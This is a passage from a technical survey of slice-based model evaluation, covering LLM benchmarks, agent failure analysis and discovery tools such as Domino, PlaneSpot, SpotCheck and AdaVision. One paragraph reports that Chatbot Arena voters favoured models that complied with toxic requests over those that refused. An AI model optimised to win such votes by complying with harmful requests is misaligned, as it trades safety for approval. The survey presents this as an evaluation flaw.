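2. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding.
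3. A clustering program divides the questions into two to ten groups by these embeddings, then divides each group again, down to single questions.
4. The language model describes each group by summarising the descriptions of the smaller groups inside it.

The program then tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a group only if every subgroup with at least 20 questions also falls below the threshold. If a model is weak at algebra only because of abstract algebra, the program examines that subgroup instead of reporting all of algebra. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

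The program doesn't correct for the number of tests, and by default it can report a group of only five questions. With a threshold of 50%, it can report such a group if the model gets all five wrong, which would happen in 3% of these groups even if the model were right half the time. The researchers checked the reported weaknesses on separate questions, and accuracy was generally below the threshold there too.

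They also used the weaknesses to generate training data. On MATH, this data raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data generated from a general description of the benchmark. The method picks a weakness at random for each new example, so, unlike Slice Tuner, it doesn't estimate where extra data would help most.

On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on questions about sensitive communication. This low ranking came from a fault in the evaluation. Many of the questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it less safe.

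*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) groups questions by the skills used to solve them, so a question can belong to many slices. GPT-4o solves each question step by step and names the skill used in each step, at several levels of detail. Applying this to 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks yielded 278 skills with at least 100 questions each. Combining the benchmarks gave 51% more slices than treating them separately.

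Three leading models of the time had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These are the extremes among hundreds of slices, and in slices of 100 questions the largest gap could exceed ten points by chance. These differences still seem real, because accuracy rose by about 3% when Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to the model with the best record on the skills it required, as measured on other questions.

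A model may score low on one skill because the questions that test it also require another. To test skills separately, the researchers turned single steps into short questions and asked each one five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their slice accuracy was low. This check misses a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Asking a person about a few examples

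A person can also define a slice by example. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, a small classifier learns from a few labelled examples to predict which inputs belong to a slice. A person then labels the inputs with the least certain predictions, and the classifier trains again. The trained classifier works as a slicing function, although it has no human-readable definition.

The researchers tested this on online comments that already had labels for groups such as "female", "Christian" and "disagree". For "disagree", the best classifier predicted membership with 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available labels (2%). This was the best test result across the settings they tried, and it required careful tuning. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels.

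The 85.8% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice was. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a function that always returned 0 would be 80% accurate. The method learned identity groups, which often share particular words, from a few hundred labels, but with the simpler classifier, results for "disagree" and "sad" barely improved before 1,000 labels. The experiment used slices that people had already defined, so it measured how few labels a method needs to recover a known slice and did not test whether it can discover a new one.

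### Agents and long tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing code or filling in forms. Agents' results can be sliced by type of task, just as a model's answers can be sliced by type of question. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 80 on several short construction tasks and below 30 on long migration tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business software tasks, agents succeeded at 56% of customer-support tasks on average, 21 percentage points below the next-hardest area. All 16 models scored lower on customer support than they did overall.

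Agent benchmarks are usually small, and results vary from run to run. The sales slice of *CRM-Agent-Bench* had only 18 tasks, so each task accounted for 5.6 percentage points of the slice's score. Gemini completed 480 of the 555 tasks in each of two runs, but 30 tasks had different outcomes in the two runs. A team that compares two agents on a slice as small as sales should run each task several times.

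A long task can also be sliced by step. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of whole tasks. If six independent steps each succeeded 89.7% of the time, all six would succeed 52% of the time. A moderate weakness in one common type of step can therefore cause many tasks to fail. The step at which a run fails may not be the one that caused the failure, because one early error can affect many later steps (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026). In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

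*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the propose-and-check approach to such runs. When an agent fails, a language model explains what the agent did wrong and which feature of the task triggered the mistake. For example, the agent may compute a result but stop before saving the required file. The system then builds new tasks with the same trigger but different data or subject matter, and runs the agent on them. If there are at least three such tasks and the error recurs in two thirds of them, the system treats the error as a habit of the agent.

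The system then gives each group of similar failures a shared description, which must fit every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. It produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures by 22 combinations of models and software. People accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong alternatives.

The new tasks are a stronger check than rereading old failures, but the test is easy to pass. The agent tries each task three times, and the task counts if the error recurs even once. An error that occurs in 30% of attempts would appear in 66% of tasks and pass the test 73% of the time. Huang and colleagues also don't run comparison tasks without the trigger, so a pass shows that the error is common but not that the trigger causes it.

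Unlike ordinary slices, which group inputs, these descriptions group only failed runs, so a team can't calculate an error rate from them. To get one, the team would have to turn the trigger into a slicing function, such as "the task requires a saved file", and score the agent on all tasks that fit.

### Wrong marks, missing ideas and shared blind spots

*HiBug2* argues that a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average, but doesn't test this. When a property is rare, even a good marking model can distort the average considerably. Suppose 5% of images show a partly hidden bicycle, and the model marks 90% of these correctly but also marks 5% of the other images. Only 49% of the marked images then belong to the slice. By the membership-error formula, a real gap of 30 points would appear as about 14. Combining tags adds further errors. If each of three tags is right 90% of the time, independently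 of the others, an image with all three properties has only a 73% chance of getting all three tags.

Checks of a language model's labels often don't measure how many labels it missed. In Moayeri and colleagues' study, other models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's skill labels relevant, and people judged 95.7% of a smaller sample relevant. This suggests that few of the labels were wrong, but it doesn't show how many relevant skills GPT-4o left out.

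A search is also limited to the properties that someone or something has proposed. In *GH-ESD*, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, those from the images reached 0.21, and the two together reached 0.73. The images therefore supplied some ideas that general knowledge had missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a failure that standard categories leave out. A simple text search showed that in 45% of the hand-crafted cases in one collection of failed runs, a provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then produced an answer that no agent had written.

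Hypotheses based on a model's errors also need testing on a holdout set, but hypotheses written without seeing any results could be used directly in a procedure such as JANUS.

The proposing or marking model can also share blind spots with the model under test, and may then leave the hardest images out of a slice, as the bicycle detector did in the earlier example. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that LADDER may inherit biases from the pretrained models it uses. In Moayeri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the tested models. Its skill labels were judged about equally relevant whether or not it had answered the question correctly. This is reassuring, but other models did most of the judging and may share some of its gaps.

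A marking model from a different company may help, though models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes. An independent record, such as a radiologist's report, is a better check.

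## How written and discovered slices compare

A written slice starts from an idea about the inputs, such as cyclists at night, while a discovered slice starts from the model's errors. Methods that ask a language model for ideas fall somewhere in between, since a program supplies the idea but the result works as a slicing function. This table compares the two approaches in their plain form, with a person writing rules or an algorithm such as Domino grouping examples:

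| Criterion | Written slices | Discovered slices |
|---|---|---|
| Can it find a weakness nobody suspected? | Only if somebody happens to write the right rule | Yes, if the embeddings reflect it |
| Can people name the slice? | Yes, from the start | Only after somebody describes it, perhaps wrongly |
| Can a team score the next model on it? | Yes, by running the same function | Not fairly, until somebody turns it into a rule |
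| What takes the most labour? | Thinking of rules and writing them | Interpreting groups and checking them |
| How exposed is it to chance findings? | Little, if the team fixes the slices in advance | Heavily, without fresh data |
| Does it suggest a remedy? | It shows what data to collect, but not whether that will help | Sometimes it points to a cause |

Slices found by searching recorded features, as SliceLine does, are a partial exception because they have readable definitions that a team can apply to the next model. But these searches are as likely as any other to find slices where the model does poorly only by chance.

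### The case for writing slices

A team can write a slicing function before seeing any results and tie it to a purpose, such as a safety requirement. When a new model arrives, the team runs the same function on the same examples, so a change in the score comes from the model. Fixing the slices in advance also limits chance findings.

The main objection to written slices is that people cannot list failures they have not imagined. Written slices can still reveal unexpected failures, such as the topics on which the Salesforce classifier did badly in the *Robustness Gym* session, but only where somebody has defined a slice.

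People also tend to write slices that are easy to define. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a website where Zeno's users share evaluations. They found 17 kinds of slice, nearly all based on existing labels or simple properties such as text length. Only one kind, the topic of a text, required machine learning. By contrast, they judged that simple rules could not easily express 32 of 41 tests that other researchers had designed for language models. One of those tests checks whether a model gives more weight to an author's opinion than to the opinions of people the author mentions.

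Even a simple idea can take a lot of work to write as a rule. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. Yang, Hong and colleagues then read 30% of those reviews and wrote a longer rule with phrases such as "close to" and "neighborhood", but it still found only 65%.

### The case for discovery

Discovery methods can find slices that nobody has listed. Spotlight found Spanish reviews that a sentiment classifier always labeled negative, although nobody had recorded the reviews' language. Some methods also give clues about how to fix a slice's errors. InfEmbed, for example, lists the training examples that most increased the slice's loss.

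The main objection to discovered slices is that many are incoherent or of no practical use. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran Domino on two strong image classifiers and had other models caption the slices it found. With one captioning method, 62% of the captions were nonsensical or did not mention the object in question, and with another, 33% were. One caption was "a photo of skiing at sandal", which no team could use to collect data.

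A group with a clear theme can mislead people too. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that recognises 90% of the zebras photographed with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. Anyone looking at that group would correctly describe it as zebras with people, but wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such photos.

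Scoring the next model on a discovered group is also difficult. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* defines discovery as learning slicing functions, but these functions take the correct label as well as the input, so they cannot run on unlabelled live data. A team could keep a list of the group's members and test the next model on those. But the group was selected partly on the old model's errors, so a new model that makes different mistakes but is no better overall will usually appear to have improved.

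### SpotCheck: when discovery fails

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to test discovery methods on models whose weaknesses they controlled. It generates simple images of coloured shapes and trains a network to tell whether an image contains a square. To plant a weakness, it mislabels every training image that has a certain combination of features, such as a square and a blue circle. They created 100 such settings, each with one to three weaknesses. The networks were about 99% accurate on images outside the planted weaknesses and almost always wrong on images inside them.

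They also introduced PlaneSpot, which compresses the tested model's embedding of each image to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence in the right answer as a third. It then clusters the images in this space and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it ranks above a cluster of ten images with eight errors, which scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

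A method found a weakness if its groups covered at least 80% of it, counting only groups that lay at least 80% inside it. The researchers ran a similar test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. Barlow is an older method that uses a decision tree:

| Method | Weaknesses found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs |
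|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The best method therefore missed about half of the planted weaknesses in photographs, even by the easier standard. The false-group figures leave out settings in which a method found nothing, which makes the weaker methods look better than they are.

Four factors made discovery harder:

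- **Several weaknesses in one model.** Every method found a smaller share of them as their number rose from one to three. Domino's own benchmark planted only one weakness in each model, so its results may be too optimistic.
- **Narrow definitions.** Weaknesses that required more features, and so covered fewer images, were harder for every method except Spotlight to find among the shapes. Among the photographs, all four methods had more trouble with narrow weaknesses such as "elephants with people" than with broad ones such as "zebras".
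- **The kind of feature.** All the methods were less likely to find weaknesses that depended on the square's position in the image. Barlow and Domino, which use embeddings from other networks, were more sensitive to the kind of feature than the two methods that use the tested model's own.
- **The settings.** In trial runs, Spotlight found 88% of the weaknesses when its window had to cover at least 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half with a minimum of 0.5% or 4%. A team that does not know its model's weaknesses has no such score to guide its choice.

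Many of the failures came from merging several weaknesses into one group. The researchers looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten settings where it did this most. In eight, the weaknesses were easy to tell apart by eye, so a person looking at the map might have avoided the clustering's mistake.

These planted weaknesses were much more extreme than most real ones. When the researchers mislabelled only 30% of the images in each slice, the network learned all the intended weaknesses in five of 50 settings. Leaving the slice out of the training data produced no weaknesses. Milder weaknesses are probably harder to discover because they cause fewer errors.

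### What people conclude from discovered slices

SpotCheck scores the groups that a method returns, but it does not test whether people who look at those groups learn anything true about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or had practical experience with it.

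The model was an image network trained to recognise objects in COCO photographs, with no planted weaknesses. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that picked images at random from those the model had got wrong. Each student saw 12 of these 60 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each group.

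For each group, the students saw 20 images with the model's errors outlined in red. They wrote one description that fitted as many images as possible, marked the images that matched it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. The 180 descriptions served as hypotheses about where the model does badly.

To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank the giraffe photographs by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of a giraffe". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching images. They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136.

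The choice of comparison affects the results because CLIP favours clear, typical views. For example, the model recognised 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's top 100 but only 58% of all the broccoli. The full version of *Where Does My Model Underperform?* therefore repeats the analysis in two other ways, by comparing the matching images with all photographs of the object and by also changing how CLIP searched for matches:

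| Source of the 20 images | Images matching the description | Correct: main check | Correct: compared with all photographs | Correct: different search as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino's groups led to significantly more correct hypotheses than random errors did on all three checks. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors was not significant on any of them. Students found the groups from both methods easier to describe than the random errors. The order of the methods is more reliable than the percentages, which vary widely with the check. Even the order may be partly due to CLIP, since Domino used CLIP embeddings to form its groups and the researchers used CLIP to find the test images.

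Coherence, measured by the number of images that matched a student's description, had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think the methods pick out high-error samples that do not represent everything that fits the description, as in the zebra example.

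The students also disagreed with each other. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three wrote different ones for 30%. Naming a discovered slice therefore takes judgement, so two engineers may collect different data for the same group.

The study was small and covered only one model and everyday photographs. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better than these students, or disagree in other ways. The students also could not look up more images to test their ideas, although several wanted to.

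A lead on an algorithm benchmark is not enough to show that a method will help developers understand their models better. PlaneSpot found more planted weaknesses than Domino in both of Plumb and colleagues' tests, but Domino's groups led to more correct hypotheses. The difference in correct hypotheses fell just short of significance in the main check (p = 0.06), so it is unclear which method is better for people. To show that a method improves developers' understanding, researchers have to collect people's conclusions and test them on examples outside the discovered groups.

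Few have done so. *HiBug2* reports a user study with four participants, all of whom preferred it to its predecessor on every criterion. The participants judged whether the slices seemed coherent and useful, and Johnson and colleagues found such impressions unreliable.

### Turning a discovered group into a slicing function

The two approaches work well together, because a team can use discovery to find a possible weakness and then test it with a slicing function. The team can run a discovery method on one part of its data, describe a promising group and write a function for that description. It then runs the function on the holdout set, where the function also selects matching examples that the model gets right. If the model still performs poorly on the slice, the team adds the function to its regular report and can score every later model on it.

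Writing a slicing function no longer takes much labour if a language model can judge which texts belong to the slice. Yang, Hong and colleagues built SemSlicer, a tool that turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question with a few worked examples, then has a smaller model answer it for every text. Running it on 6,000 online comments cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

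In a test on 26 slices with known members, SemSlicer's best automatic version had an average F1 of 71.6 for membership, yet it identified all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Its membership errors did hide part of the problem on comments that mention gay people. A toxicity classifier's accuracy on this slice was 10.7 points below average when people identified the comments that belonged to it, and 5.7 points below when SemSlicer did.

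People often revise a definition once they see what it captures. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words such as "she". The researcher realised they were really interested in power imbalances between people, and new slices took seven minutes to produce. A team that revises a slice after seeing the model's scores needs fresh data for the final test.

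### VISLIX and other interactive tools

Several tools let people refine discovered groups on screen. The Apple team's tool based on *GH-ESD* lets users choose which of the proposed hypotheses to test. *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) describes a tool for finding biased associations in models such as CLIP. In one example, a user investigating which people the model associates with "CEO" collects pictures of people with glasses and finds a strong association. The tool then offers similar-looking pictures with the opposite result. These are of women with glasses, so the user can see that the first pictures mostly showed men. Such counterexamples directly address the problem in the zebra example.

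*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for object detectors that clusters missed objects and false detections by their appearance and surroundings. Language models write an explanation for each cluster. Users can edit a slice, create one by selecting a region of the map, or search for a description.

Six engineers and researchers with experience of driver-assistance systems each used VISLIX for half an hour. One noticed a dense patch on the map that the algorithm had not marked as a slice. It contained people with horses, and only 32% of the detections there were correct. The experts also traced some errors to missing or inconsistent labels, which need a different fix from a weakness in the model. Some of the written explanations were wrong. According to one, towels and pillows caused false detections of dogs, but the detector had probably found only part of each dog.

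Another expert suspected that snow caused errors and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had five false detections and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. But VISLIX builds such a slice from errors and adds a correct detection only if it closely resembles one of them, so the slice may leave out snowy cars that the detector recognised easily. To find out whether snow is a weakness, the team would need a slicing function that captures every snowy image.

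Yan and colleagues also tested whether the slices could improve a person detector. They trained the detector for one more round on training images that resembled eight slices the experts had saved. Its mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 75.4 to between 78.5 and 78.8, depending on how they picked the images, whereas one more round on the ordinary training data lowered it to 72.7. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers appear to have measured it on the same validation images in which the experts had found the slices.

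### AdaVision

The strongest evidence for a combined approach comes from AdaVision, Gao and colleagues' tool. A user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching pictures from five billion web images. The user marks a few of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the tool looks for more pictures that resemble both the topic and the failures. GPT-3 suggests further topics. The user can also narrow a topic, for example to stop signs partly covered by snow. The slice then has a name that the user has already tried on many images.

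Forty people with graduate-level training each tested an image classifier (ViT-H/14), an object detector or a captioning model. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes using the full tool and the same time using a plain image search. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two failure-prone topics with the full tool, compared with one person with the plain search.

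Gao and colleagues then compared 30 AdaVision topics with Domino's captions, leaving out the nonsensical ones. They retrieved new images for each and measured how often two classifiers failed:

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two captioning methods | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

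Users had searched for failures only in ViT-H/14, so the ResNet-50 results show that a named slice found using one model can reveal weaknesses in another. The comparison with Domino is less fair, because Domino could search only a standard validation set, on which both classifiers already did well, while AdaVision had billions of images and a person helping with the search.

To repair ViT-H/14, the researchers trained it further on 600 images from the AdaVision topics. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 web images of the same objects chosen without regard to failures. The control topics in this table covered objects that the repair might have harmed, such as microwaves in kitchens, because the model had mistaken bananas on kitchen counters for microwaves:

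| Further training | New images of the weak topics | Weak topics, images from Google | Control topics | Standard test (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 76.7% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary images | 82.5% | 82.9% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| AdaVision images | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 88.4% |

Ordinary images produced slightly more than half of the 18.6-point gain on the weak topics, so the benefit of choosing images by topic was about nine points. The repair did no measurable harm elsewhere. It covered only six kinds of object and one round of testing, and a web collection helps little with specialised images such as X-rays. The failure rates also don't measure how often a product's users will encounter images on the weak topics. A team has to run a slicing function for each topic on its own live data to find that out.
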